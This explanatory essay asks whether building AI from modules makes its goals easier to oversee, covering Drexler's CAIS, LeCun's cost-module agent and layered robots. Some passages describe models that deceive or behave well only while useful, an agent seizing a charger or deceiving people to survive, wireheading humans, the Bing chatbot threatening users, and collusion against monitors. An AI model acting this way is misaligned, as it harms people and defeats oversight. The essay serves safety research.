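# Does building AI from specialized modules make its goals easier to oversee?

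## What is a module, and what would it mean to oversee a goal inside one?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another. Engineers build cars and computers from such parts, and biologists find something similar in bodies and brains. Modularity matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because it might make an AI system's goals easier to oversee. If whatever the system steers towards were confined to one part, people could inspect that part and change it if they disliked what they found. Researchers disagree about whether such systems are feasible, and about whether the part labelled "goal" would contain the system's actual goal.

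Suppose a company builds an assistant that arranges business trips from three modules. A world model predicts the results of a booking, such as a one-in-five chance of missing a forty-minute connection in Frankfurt. A planner puts together possible itineraries and sends each one to the world model. An evaluator scores each predicted outcome, and the assistant books the itinerary with the highest score. Someone who wanted to know the assistant's goal would look at the evaluator. If it gave one airline high scores regardless of price, an engineer could find the fault there and correct it without changing the world model.

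That works well enough if a programmer wrote the evaluator as a formula. It is less clear that it works if all three parts were trained. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, counting some more than others, and passes on a result. The values that set how much each connection counts are the network's parameters, and the large language models behind chatbots have billions of them. Training sets these values. It starts with random ones, then many times over it measures how wrong the output is on some examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all the changes together. This procedure is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training that adapts an existing network to a narrower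 purpose.

Gradient descent keeps changes that lower the error, whichever part of the network they are in. If the company trained the trip assistant end to end, it would correct all three parts based only on the final booking. The planner might then become biased towards one airline and never propose the others, while the evaluator would look impartial.

Many networks aren't divided into parts, even in name. A dense model uses all its parameters on every input, so its design doesn't assign different jobs to different parts (a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, sends each piece of text through only a few of many small networks). Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. One neuron may therefore be part of the patterns for "airline", "Tuesday" and "apology", and an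 overseer who switched it off would disturb all three.

### Parts that are nearly separate

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of what makes something a distinct part of a system in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

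Simon described this with a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When the table groups the cubicles by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In a system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. So once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the entire building.

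An overseer would like the evaluator to be like a room in Simon's example, where a single thermometer is enough. Someone could then study the evaluator more or less alone and summarize the rest of the assistant by what passes through the interface. But near-decomposability comes in degrees, and the weaker the links between modules must be (the smaller ε), the fewer systems qualify. A module's parts also don't have to be close together. Simon remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, so a module in a neural network could consist of neurons scattered across many layers. He also allowed for an exception. An economy is nearly decomposable into industries, except that consumption is strongly linked to most of them. An evaluator that scores every plan, and whose scores shape every later plan, could be a similar exception.

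### Structure, function and the measure Q

Simon's definition concerns how much the parts interact and leaves open what each part does. Biologists have long had to distinguish structure from function. Winther (2001), in *Varieties of Modules*, distinguished structural modules, such as the bones of a vertebrate, from modules that biologists identify by their activity, such as the liver with its particular chemical reactions. He added that a module may serve one function, several, or none. An insect's compound eye and a human eye serve the same function but have quite different structures.

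The corresponding terms for AI systems are structural modularity, meaning separation visible in the wiring or design, and functional modularity, meaning separation in what the parts do. The trip assistant is structurally modular if its three blocks have few connections between them. It is functionally modular if only the block labelled "evaluator" does the evaluating.

Structural modularity has a standard measure, Q, which compares the links inside each module with the number that chance would put there. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, set it out in a form equivalent to this one:

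Q = sum over modules of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside the module, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes. A node's degree is the number of links that touch it. The term L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The squared term is the share expected there if links were placed at random while every node kept its degree.

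Two triangles joined by a single link have m = 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 links in total, with L = 3 inside each triangle, or module. Each triangle has two nodes of degree 2 and one of degree 3, where the joining link attaches, so d = 7. Each module contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Two modules of equal size with no link between them would score 0.5, the maximum for two modules. By the usual rule of thumb, which Fortunato and Barthélemy repeat, a value above 0.3 to 0.4 is a clear sign of modules.

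The rule can mislead even for ordinary networks. A random network can reach a high Q by chance, so a score means little unless compared with those of random networks of the same size. Searching for the division with the highest Q can also miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 clusters, each made of five fully connected nodes, with one link from each cluster to the next. The obvious division into 30 modules scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs scores 0.888.

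Neural networks add another difficulty because their connections have strengths and signs, and an analyst has to choose how to turn these into links before computing anything. A connection's strength may not reflect its importance, since two strong connections may cancel each other out and a single weak one may carry information that everything else depends on.

A small experiment showed how poorly Q can indicate function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could so specialize in reading its own digit, and needed only one bit from the other half, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even. The researchers then varied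 the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and measured specialization in three ways. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, just short of its maximum, and the third did not rise substantially until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, the halves could show little or no specialization.

That is almost exactly the score of the two triangles. In the network from Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, it means the halves share about one in six of the possible cross-connections, or some 1,700 in each direction, though the task requires them to exchange only a single bit. They found the same pattern with smaller halves of 25 neurons, which specialized only weakly even above 0.4. These are toy networks, and the threshold might well move if the task required the halves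 to exchange more. Still, the result is enough to show that we can't infer a module's function from a wiring diagram.

### Disabling a part to see what it does

A more direct test is ablation, which means disabling part of a network and seeing which abilities suffer. The method comes from the study of brain injuries. A single ablation proves little, because if damage to a part ruins task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may simply be harder and more easily disrupted by any damage. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs function 1 but not function 2, while damage to area B does the reverse. The standard example, also used in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

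Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on six language models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, gave those neurons the values they would have had on a slightly different problem (86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15, for instance), and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 on tasks in other domains. The errors came close to a textbook double dissociation. Altering language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the models' ability to reason, while altering physical-reasoning neurons led the models to write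 well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

A double dissociation is better evidence of functional modularity than a high Q, but it doesn't prove that the models contain modules in any strong sense. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks with no separable components, and Béna and Goodman warn that studies relying on single lesions can mislead about causes. Another lesion study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), isolated circuits for particular language functions but also found that the models' different patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

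These experiments also differ from the trip assistant case because Han and colleagues tested abilities, not goals. If an engineer disables the evaluator and the assistant starts booking absurd trips, it may have lost its goal or the competence to pursue one. It would be stronger evidence that the evaluator held the goal if the assistant still planned well, but towards something else.

### Three things called a goal

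Even that test presupposes some agreement about what a goal is, and the word has at least three uses. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) name each in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose among possible networks. For the trip assistant, it might be the rating that travellers give afterwards. The mesa-objective is an objective that the trained network represents internally and uses to search among possible outputs, though a network need not have one. The behavioral objective is what the system appears to optimize, as an ideal observer would infer from its behavior.

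These three can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective is "reach a door", but pursuing "reach something red" would have earned the same reward throughout training. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which objective the agent learned. Behaviour can also serve an end without coming from any representation of that end. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

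We can test whether a system represents a goal without looking inside it. According to Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a hallmark of goals is that they combine with new knowledge to guide behaviour. Psychologists use this in reward devaluation experiments, where they train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. It is evidence of a goal if the rat stops going to the old place, whereas a rat that keeps going there probably has a habit.

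Signs of a goal are often harder to read in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through small grid mazes towards a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether collecting keys was a minor goal of the model or a habit from text in which keys are useful, and the researchers note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They also warn that a system with a bad internal goal might behave well for as long as doing so is useful to it.

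The hope is that modules will make the represented goal easier to oversee. The base objective is already visible, since people wrote it down or at least chose the data behind it, and a behavioural pattern isn't located anywhere an engineer could reach.

### What an overseer could do, and what would have to be true

If the evaluator did hold the trip assistant's goal, an overseer would have several options. The least intrusive is to read the evaluator, which means finding out which outcomes it ranks above others. Looking at its scores isn't enough because, as Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two scoring functions with quite different numbers can express the same preferences. The overseer could also test the evaluator alone on invented trips, including ones too rare or too dangerous to try in practice.

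Other options change the system. An engineer might edit the evaluator so that price counts for more, or replace it with one the company has already checked. The engineer could also remove it, which is ablation used as a remedy, but this makes sense mainly for parts the assistant can do without. The overseer could also leave a module as it is and limit what it receives. If the evaluator's input doesn't reveal, directly or indirectly, who is travelling, it cannot favour the directors.

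For these operations to deliver what their advocates want, five conditions have to hold.

1. The parts are functionally separate. Few connections and a high Q don't guarantee this, as Béna and Goodman's halves show. Where it fails, an edit to the evaluator also changes what the assistant predicts or how it plans.

2. The parts match human concepts. A network might divide cleanly along lines for which people have no words, and an overseer could then take out a part without being able to say what it was for.

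3. The goal lies in one of them. The planner that never proposes certain airlines breaks this condition even if every part has a distinct and intelligible job. Some goals may not fit into an evaluator at all. Abel and Ho cite a proof that, for some ways of sorting courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable, no reward function that looks only at the latest state will draw the line correctly. An assistant with such an evaluator could respect a line of that kind only if something elsewhere in the system helped to draw it.

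4. All this survives further training. Companies fine-tune their models repeatedly, and each round may shift work from one part to another while the labels stay where they were.

5. The whole behaves as the parts suggest. Simon thought that in a complex system, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". Abel and Ho give a small example. One good route takes a rat to a large piece of cheese by way of a small blue piece on one side, and another takes it there by way of a small pink piece on the other. A rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both of the small ones.

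## Why might separate modules make an AI's goals easier to oversee?

People who hope that an AI system could meet these conditions mostly reason from engineering. Programmers have long divided large programs into parts with defined interfaces, because nobody can understand, test or repair a large program all at once. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for building advanced AI the same way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He called his proposal Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

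### Services in place of an agent

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk imagined a single agent with general abilities that would pursue its own goals and keep improving itself. Drexler proposes using a large collection of services to do the same work. A service takes a request, delivers a particular result within limits on time and computing power, and stops. One of his main examples is a superhuman translator, which might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but would still only turn one text into another. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task even though no single system could do everything.

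In a modular system, developers give each service a narrow objective, such as translating accurately with little computation. The broad, long-range goals stay with the people and organizations that order the services. Drexler thinks those goals can still be harmful. He expects organizations to use AI to pursue power and resources, and he counts help for "bad actors" among the risks of his own proposal. But an overseer who wanted to know what a project was for could ask the people in charge instead of searching a neural network for its goals.

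Drexler expects the networks inside the services to stay opaque, and he puts oversight at their boundaries, where developers choose what data a component receives, what objective it trains on and which other components it can reach. A component can't pass on information it never had, even if nobody can interpret its internal code. People can also monitor the calls between services. Nobody would be surprised if a system that organizes food production called on a service for preparing meals, but a call to a service for synthesizing neurotoxins could set off a warning.

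Under CAIS, developers would train components separately and then connect them. This would largely meet two of the conditions by design, since the components start out functionally separate and have tasks that people can name. Drexler assumes, but does not show, that a component's only goal is the one it was assigned.

### How narrow is a narrow part?

A separate component is easier to test. Drexler's favourite candidate is a model that predicts whether people would approve of a given outcome, much like the trip assistant's evaluator. Testers could give it thousands of invented outcomes and compare its predictions with people's opinions. The same test would be less informative for a general agent. An agent with its own goals might have a reason to give the answers its testers hoped for, while a model that only predicts approval has no plan that a false answer could advance.

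That reasoning works only if the component is as narrow as its label suggests. Stuart Armstrong's *Intelligence modules* (2015) develops an idea of Drexler's for splitting an AI into modules for motivation, probability estimates, models of the world, language and so on. It points out that the language module could be a general intelligence with a motivation to understand language. That module would pass its tests, and the overseer would have installed a second agent instead of a tool.

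Armstrong listed several requirements that might rule this out. The module's program should be as short as possible for its purpose. It should keep working when noise disturbs its inputs, or when engineers connect it to modules from a different AI, so that it can't rely on quirks of the modules it usually works with. It should also be "distant" from other abilities, meaning that a small change to its program couldn't give it a new job. To test for this, he imagined giving the module to an AI with the opposite motivation and letting that AI flip a certain number of bits. The opposing AI would have little use for a narrow parser, but could use a general intelligence just by changing its motivation.

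*Intelligence modules* aims for functional separation but leaves open how to achieve it, and Armstrong ended by asking for suggestions. Selecting for brevity may even favour general reasoning over narrow skill, since one general procedure can be shorter than the thousands of special rules that a narrow parser needs. There is also no clear way to measure how far a network is from having another ability, though the amount of fine-tuning needed to change its job might be a rough guide. Today's language models do badly by that standard, because a different instruction is often enough to change their job.

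Drexler thinks that pressure for efficiency will keep components narrow, much as designing a car for racing sacrifices passenger space. If developers penalize a component for the computing power it uses, training should remove abilities that its task doesn't require. He expects such components to have no spare computing power for thinking about world domination. The same pressure should discourage long-range plans, since predicting next year's events doesn't help a system translate text, and training should remove such predictions if developers penalize the computation involved.

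This seems right where extra abilities cost more and don't help with the task. It is less convincing for language, where Drexler expects broad knowledge to improve the result. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) points out that his distinction concerns a system's goals and not its knowledge, because software is more of an agent when its goals cover many domains and long periods. A translator could perhaps know all of chemistry without trying to do anything with it, but an overseer would still need evidence that a component with broad knowledge has narrow goals, and its low running cost doesn't provide that.

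### Keeping a failure in one place

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason to prefer loosely connected parts in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his study of disasters in high-risk technologies. He argued that some systems will eventually produce accidents however careful their operators are, and he called such accidents normal. The two properties that matter most are complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, components interact in ways that operators can't easily see, and the instruments give indirect or ambiguous readings. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one component spreads to the next before anyone has time to improvise. Perrow considered nuclear plants prone to catastrophe because they have both properties.

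For AI, this suggests replacing one large, long-running model with parts that engineers assemble for a single job and then separate. Nuclear fuel factories similarly keep only small amounts of enriched uranium in one place, so that a critical mass can't form by accident. An AI developer could load only the modules a task needs, put delays and checks between them, and erase the working memory afterwards. Microsoft did a crude version of this in 2023, after its Bing chatbot threatened some users. Long sessions seemed to confuse the model, so the company limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day.

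Frequent resets would also interrupt any scheme that took many steps, if the system couldn't leave notes for its later self. That condition is hard to meet for an AI agent that works on one project for days, because it has to keep notes of some kind.

Microsoft cut the bad behaviour short without finding its source in the network. Containment is attractive because the overseer doesn't need to know where a goal is. But it assumes that the parts can be separated cleanly and will still work together after further training. If engineers retrain one module, the modules that depend on it may no longer process its output correctly. A loosely coupled system can also fail because of how its parts interact, even if each part works properly.

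### A goal with a place of its own

Some AI systems, such as household robots, need to pursue a goal over time. A designer can still put that goal in its own module, where people could read and replace it.

Simple modular systems already exist. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes one that picks advertisements. One module lists the ads the system could show. Another removes those that would break the law, such as gambling ads shown to minors, by applying rules that programmers wrote with the company's legal department. A predictive model then estimates the profit from each remaining ad, and the system shows the one with the highest estimate. An auditor could examine the rules and the profit metric without understanding the predictive model.

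According to Holtman, companies routinely use designs like this. They suit advertising because the possible actions can be listed and the rules concern things a program can recognize, like the viewer's age. Even here, the goal lies only partly in one readable block. If the most profitable ads are the ones that exploit people's compulsions, the predictive model will favour them, and the auditor won't find that in the rules or the metric.

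Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed something much more ambitious in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2022) described it as a position paper, and it sketches an agent that acts by minimizing a cost:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
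4. A cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which stands for the agent's discomfort.
5. The actor revises its proposal until the total cost is low, carries out the first action and starts again.
6. A short-term memory keeps a record of states and costs, from which part of the cost module can learn.

One further module, the configurator, adjusts all the others to the task at hand.

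The cost of a state s has two components:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Programmers hard-wire the intrinsic cost (IC), and training can't change it. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Roughly, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the pain of a burn and the critic to the fear of fire. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost would penalize. LeCun also suggested terms that would make human company pleasant for the agent and human pain unpleasant. He wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

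The design puts the agent's permanent goals in one place, but it protects the intrinsic cost much better than it protects what the intrinsic cost depends on. Suppose a robot is comparing two plans. As far ahead as its world model can see, plan A has an intrinsic cost of 2 and plan B a cost of 1. The critic puts the later costs at 3 for A and 1 for B, so the robot chooses B, with a total of 2 against 5. If B's later cost is really 9, B was the worse plan by the robot's own hard-wired standard, with a total of 10 against 5. That standard hadn't changed; the mistake was in the critic, a trained network that an overseer can't simply read.

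Other trained parts matter too. The intrinsic cost scores states as the perception module and the world model represent them, and if both keep learning, the pattern that used to stand for "person in pain" may come to stand for something else. The same code would then penalize the wrong thing. LeCun also allows the configurator to modulate the intrinsic cost in order to produce different behaviour at different times, so a badly trained configurator might turn down the term that protects people. His design therefore assumes that the goal stays in the cost module and that further training leaves its meaning alone. (Taken literally, his rule that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost from outside would also stop an engineer from correcting it.)

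Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to motivate brain-like AI of this kind, thinks the problem starts earlier, with choosing what to put in the module. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he considers hunger, pain and curiosity, three terms that LeCun mentions. If hunger means a low battery, a capable agent that expects people to refuse it a recharge can lower its future cost by taking control of a charger or deceiving anyone who would stop it. Almost any goal gives an agent similar reasons to survive and gain resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms wouldn't solve this, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives it the same reasons to survive and gain resources.

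The terms meant to make an AI kind are harder to specify, because nobody knows how to write "human joy is pleasant" as code. Byrnes guessed that LeCun might have in mind a network trained on human ratings. People would watch video from the robot and rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. The network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers would then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. But an agent might earn a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips, so that they thanked it over and over.

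Byrnes uses that scene to illustrate a technical problem. The frozen network and the critic both have to rate situations unlike any in their training, while the planner searches for whatever they rate best. If either one gives some bizarre situation too low a cost, the search will tend to find it. His example also shows that a hard-wired cost isn't necessarily readable, since the frozen part is itself a trained network.

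Byrnes allows that a solution is possible in principle, because some mechanism in human brains makes most people care about others. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture in response to him. LeCun regards safety as an engineering problem, like making cars or aircraft safe, and has continued to present his approach as a route to steerable AI. The comparison is reassuring only if dangerous errors show up in testing, and some of the errors Byrnes describes might appear only once the planner is capable enough to exploit them. Still, a separate cost module at least makes the problem definite, because developers have to decide what code to put in it, while a network without such a module has no specific place for that code.

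### Would people build integrated agents anyway?

A sound modular design won't help much if developers find that something else works better. *Relationship to Existing Approaches* cites writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 argument that AI tools face economic pressure to become agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can choose which data and experiments to learn from, so it should be faster and more capable. AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection to Drexler's report, that an integrated agent may outcompete a collection of services.

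Drexler replies that buyers want results, such as a finished spacecraft design, and don't care whether an agent produced them. He argues that a general agent would need all the services' abilities and a way to coordinate them, and that combining them in one system makes none of this simpler. CAIS can also include agents with limited tasks, and a service that coordinates the others behind a single interface. He concedes that the need for speed may favour handing tactical decisions to AI, for example on a battlefield. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest equally good options to a person.

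This argument is more persuasive about what people could build than about what they will build. Drexler himself thought someone would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to. He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. CAIS therefore also depends on the combined system behaving as its parts suggest, which Drexler acknowledges and says needs more study.

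Nate Soares questioned whether the line exists for long projects. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argued that a system that can complete a long, difficult task must keep finding ways around obstacles, and that doing so is much of what it means to want something. If he's right, only short or narrow tasks avoid the problem. Drexler would divide a long project so that no component has the whole project as its task. But something still has to coordinate the components, and if the coordinator is an AI, it may well have the long-range goal. *Relationship to Existing Approaches* accepts this and proposes using agents to coordinate narrow components, with smaller, trusted models checking what the larger ones produce.

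Drexler's more recent *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which AI models compete to propose plans and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialized agents then carry out parts of the chosen plan on fixed budgets, while separate systems monitor the work. Safety would come from the arrangement, so no single model would have to be trustworthy. The models might collude, but Drexler argues that collusion is easy only among a few similar systems that communicate freely, and becomes fragile among many different systems with opposed roles and few channels between them. He thinks developers already have practical reasons to want that variety, since diverse critics catch more mistakes.

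Current practice only partly supports Drexler's view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he observes that systems with several components have become dominant and that "agentic" software mostly organizes work around tasks, as he had expected. But many of these components are copies of one general model with different instructions, so modular software often relies on a single model for most of its reasoning. A proposer and a critic that share all their parameters are likely to have the same blind spots.

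Drexler also writes there that goal-directed behaviour in AI consists of learned patterns that context activates, and that goals are not an "organizing principle" of such systems. On this view, an overseer would usually be mistaken to look for a goal module inside a model, because the goal would come with the task. Yet he includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other aim, among the real risks that remain. The critics and monitors he proposes would have to detect such a model from its outputs, with no goal module to inspect. He has argued that they could do this but has not yet demonstrated it.

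## What happened when robots were built in layers?

Roboticists have tried modular designs since the 1980s. At first, most divided a robot's controller by function, much as LeCun would later divide his agent. One part built a model of the world from sensor readings, a second used the model to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unexpected result, the robot could carry out the next steps in the wrong place. Someone then had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop, which Gat called "running researcher syndrome".

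Rodney Brooks of MIT divided a robot's controller into layers by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors and adds one kind of behaviour, such as staying clear of objects. He called this design the subsumption architecture and described it in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986).

### Layers that override one another

Each layer consists of several modules, and each module is a finite state machine, a small program that is in one of a few states and moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and communicate only through wires, which carry messages from one module's output to another's input.

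Higher layers take control through extra wires attached to lower layers. A message on an inhibiting wire blocks a module's output for a set time. A message on a suppressing wire blocks a module's usual input and replaces it, so the module acts on the message as if it had come from the usual source.

Brooks built the layers from the bottom up. The avoid layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the wander layer moves it around aimlessly, and the explore layer picks distant places and steers the robot toward them. His rule was to debug each layer thoroughly before adding the next and never change it afterwards. He planned eight layers, ending with reasoning about how objects behave, but by 1986 he had finished two and part of a third.

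Suppose the robot is crossing a room towards a place that the explore layer has picked, and a person steps in front of it.

1. The avoid layer maps nearby objects by sonar. It treats each object as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the person comes twice as close, their push becomes four times as strong.
2. With no other layers running, the avoid layer would turn this total into a command to retreat.
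3. The explore layer's path planner keeps sending the heading of its destination. These messages suppress the random headings that the wander layer generates every ten seconds or so.
4. A steering module in the wander layer adds the planner's heading to the push from the avoid layer. The result is a direction that leads around the person, and it suppresses the avoid layer's command to retreat.
5. If the person is directly ahead while the robot is rolling forward, a reflex in the avoid layer stops it. The higher layers leave this reflex alone.
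6. The explore layer keeps track of how far the robot has actually moved, and the planner sends corrected headings until the robot is near its destination. Then the robot goes back to wandering.

This worked on a real robot in a cluttered laboratory. When people walked in front of it, the robot detoured and still reached its destination.

### What an overseer gains, and what is missing

An overseer can test the avoid layer on a robot that has no other layers. Brooks's robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, though he noted that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". The avoid layer keeps running after the others are added. If the explore layer stops sending messages, it no longer suppresses the wander layer, and the robot wanders again. In *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, Prescott and Redgrave (1996) found a similar arrangement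 in the rat, where simple withdrawal reflexes lie beneath midbrain systems that make the animal freeze, flee or attack depending on how near a threat is.

However, disabling layers works as a kind of ablation in only one direction. Without the explore layer, the robot still wanders safely, but without the avoid layer, nothing drives the motors. There is no double dissociation, because the higher layers depend on the lower ones.

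Testing a layer alone also doesn't fully show how safe the robot will be once other layers are added. Engineers may have tested the avoid layer's command to retreat many times, but once the steering module suppresses that command, the robot's safety also depends on the steering module. Only the avoid layer's other defence, the stopping reflex, still works exactly as it did in the test.

The robot's goal is harder to find. An engineer could read the destination from the path planner, which stores it as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. But the robot has no explicit weighting of reaching the destination against keeping clear of people. That balance depends on which wires suppress which, how long each suppression lasts, and how the steering module combines pushes and headings.

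Brooks described a robot whose explore layer sometimes picked a destination behind a wall because of sonar errors. The robot drove towards it until the pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, and then stood still. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for somewhere else to go. No module represented giving up, though an observer might say that the robot had given up and chosen a new goal.

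In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks wrote that in his robots "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors", and he regarded this as a strength. One program followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable visual routines. It chased a trash can on a string and a pink plastic flamingo, although nothing in it represented an object. Brooks conceded that designers couldn't guarantee in advance that useful behaviour would emerge. They relied on careful work and unproven expectations.

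In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks wrote that such a robot should "appear to an observer to have coherence of action and goals" and should meet its designer's long-term goals for it. So the goals are ones that an observer attributes to the robot or that its designer holds. He added that the meaning of a message depends on where its wire leads, and that no other part of the system can interpret it. An overseer who tapped a wire would therefore need to know the whole wiring diagram to understand the messages it carried.

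Brooks made a six-legged robot named Attila easier to read by giving it conditions such as "panic" and "drowsiness", each with a level from 0 to 15. Any process could raise a level, which then fell by default at one unit every twelve seconds. These conditions made some behaviours more likely, much as hormones do in animals. After walking over rough ground, for example, Attila reacted more "fearfully" when something touched its whiskers. A person could learn something about what the robot would do next by monitoring a few of these levels. But Brooks thought the number of conditions had to stay small, because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy. *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture* describes the underlying dilemma. Without central control, it is hard to specify which module has priority, but a central controller that focuses the system's attention may miss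 dangers.

### Where the layers got in each other's way

The most ambitious robot of this kind was Herbert, which looked for empty soda cans in offices and took them from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send each other messages. When Herbert found a can, it lined itself up and stopped, and the arm began to move because sensors showed that the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could hand it a can. Brooks admired how readily this let the robot take advantage of lucky accidents. An overseer might like it less, because there was no "can found" message to check or block.

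Gat reports that Herbert was very unreliable and that there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. No later subsumption robot matched its abilities. He suspected that the architecture lacked ways to manage complexity, and he quotes two researchers who had reached that conclusion by trying the architecture themselves.

In *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported on a controller they had built for a simulated aircraft. Their main complaint was that the architecture was not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers couldn't design the layers independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. In Brooks's own robot, for example, the steering module takes the total push from inside the avoid layer,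 so changing the scale of that number would also change how the robot steered. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer prevents such accidents, but it also keeps engineers from fixing faults in that layer.

Hartley and Pipitone also objected that letting behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, rarely helped, because very similar situations could call for different actions depending on the context. They added that a low layer should sometimes override a high one, which reverses the basic principle of the design.

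The layers were visible in the design and clearly named, but they weren't functionally separate. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to edit one part of a system without changing the rest. By 1990, Brooks was using a newer programming language that grouped modules into behaviours, and one behaviour could not access the modules inside another.

### Three layers with separate jobs

Other roboticists kept the layers but changed how they were connected. Gat describes Tooth, a small 1989 robot that collected styrofoam cups. Its higher layers gave lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results, so the designer of a higher layer needed to know only what the lower layer accepted, not how it worked. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat acknowledges that Herbert had a much harder job. The goal was still spread through the code,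 and nobody could give either robot a new task without rewriting its program.

At least three groups then independently arrived at a design that fixed this. In Gat's version, a controller with almost no memory runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall. A sequencer selects which behaviour to run next and keeps a record of what has happened so far. A deliberator does the slow computation, such as planning a route.

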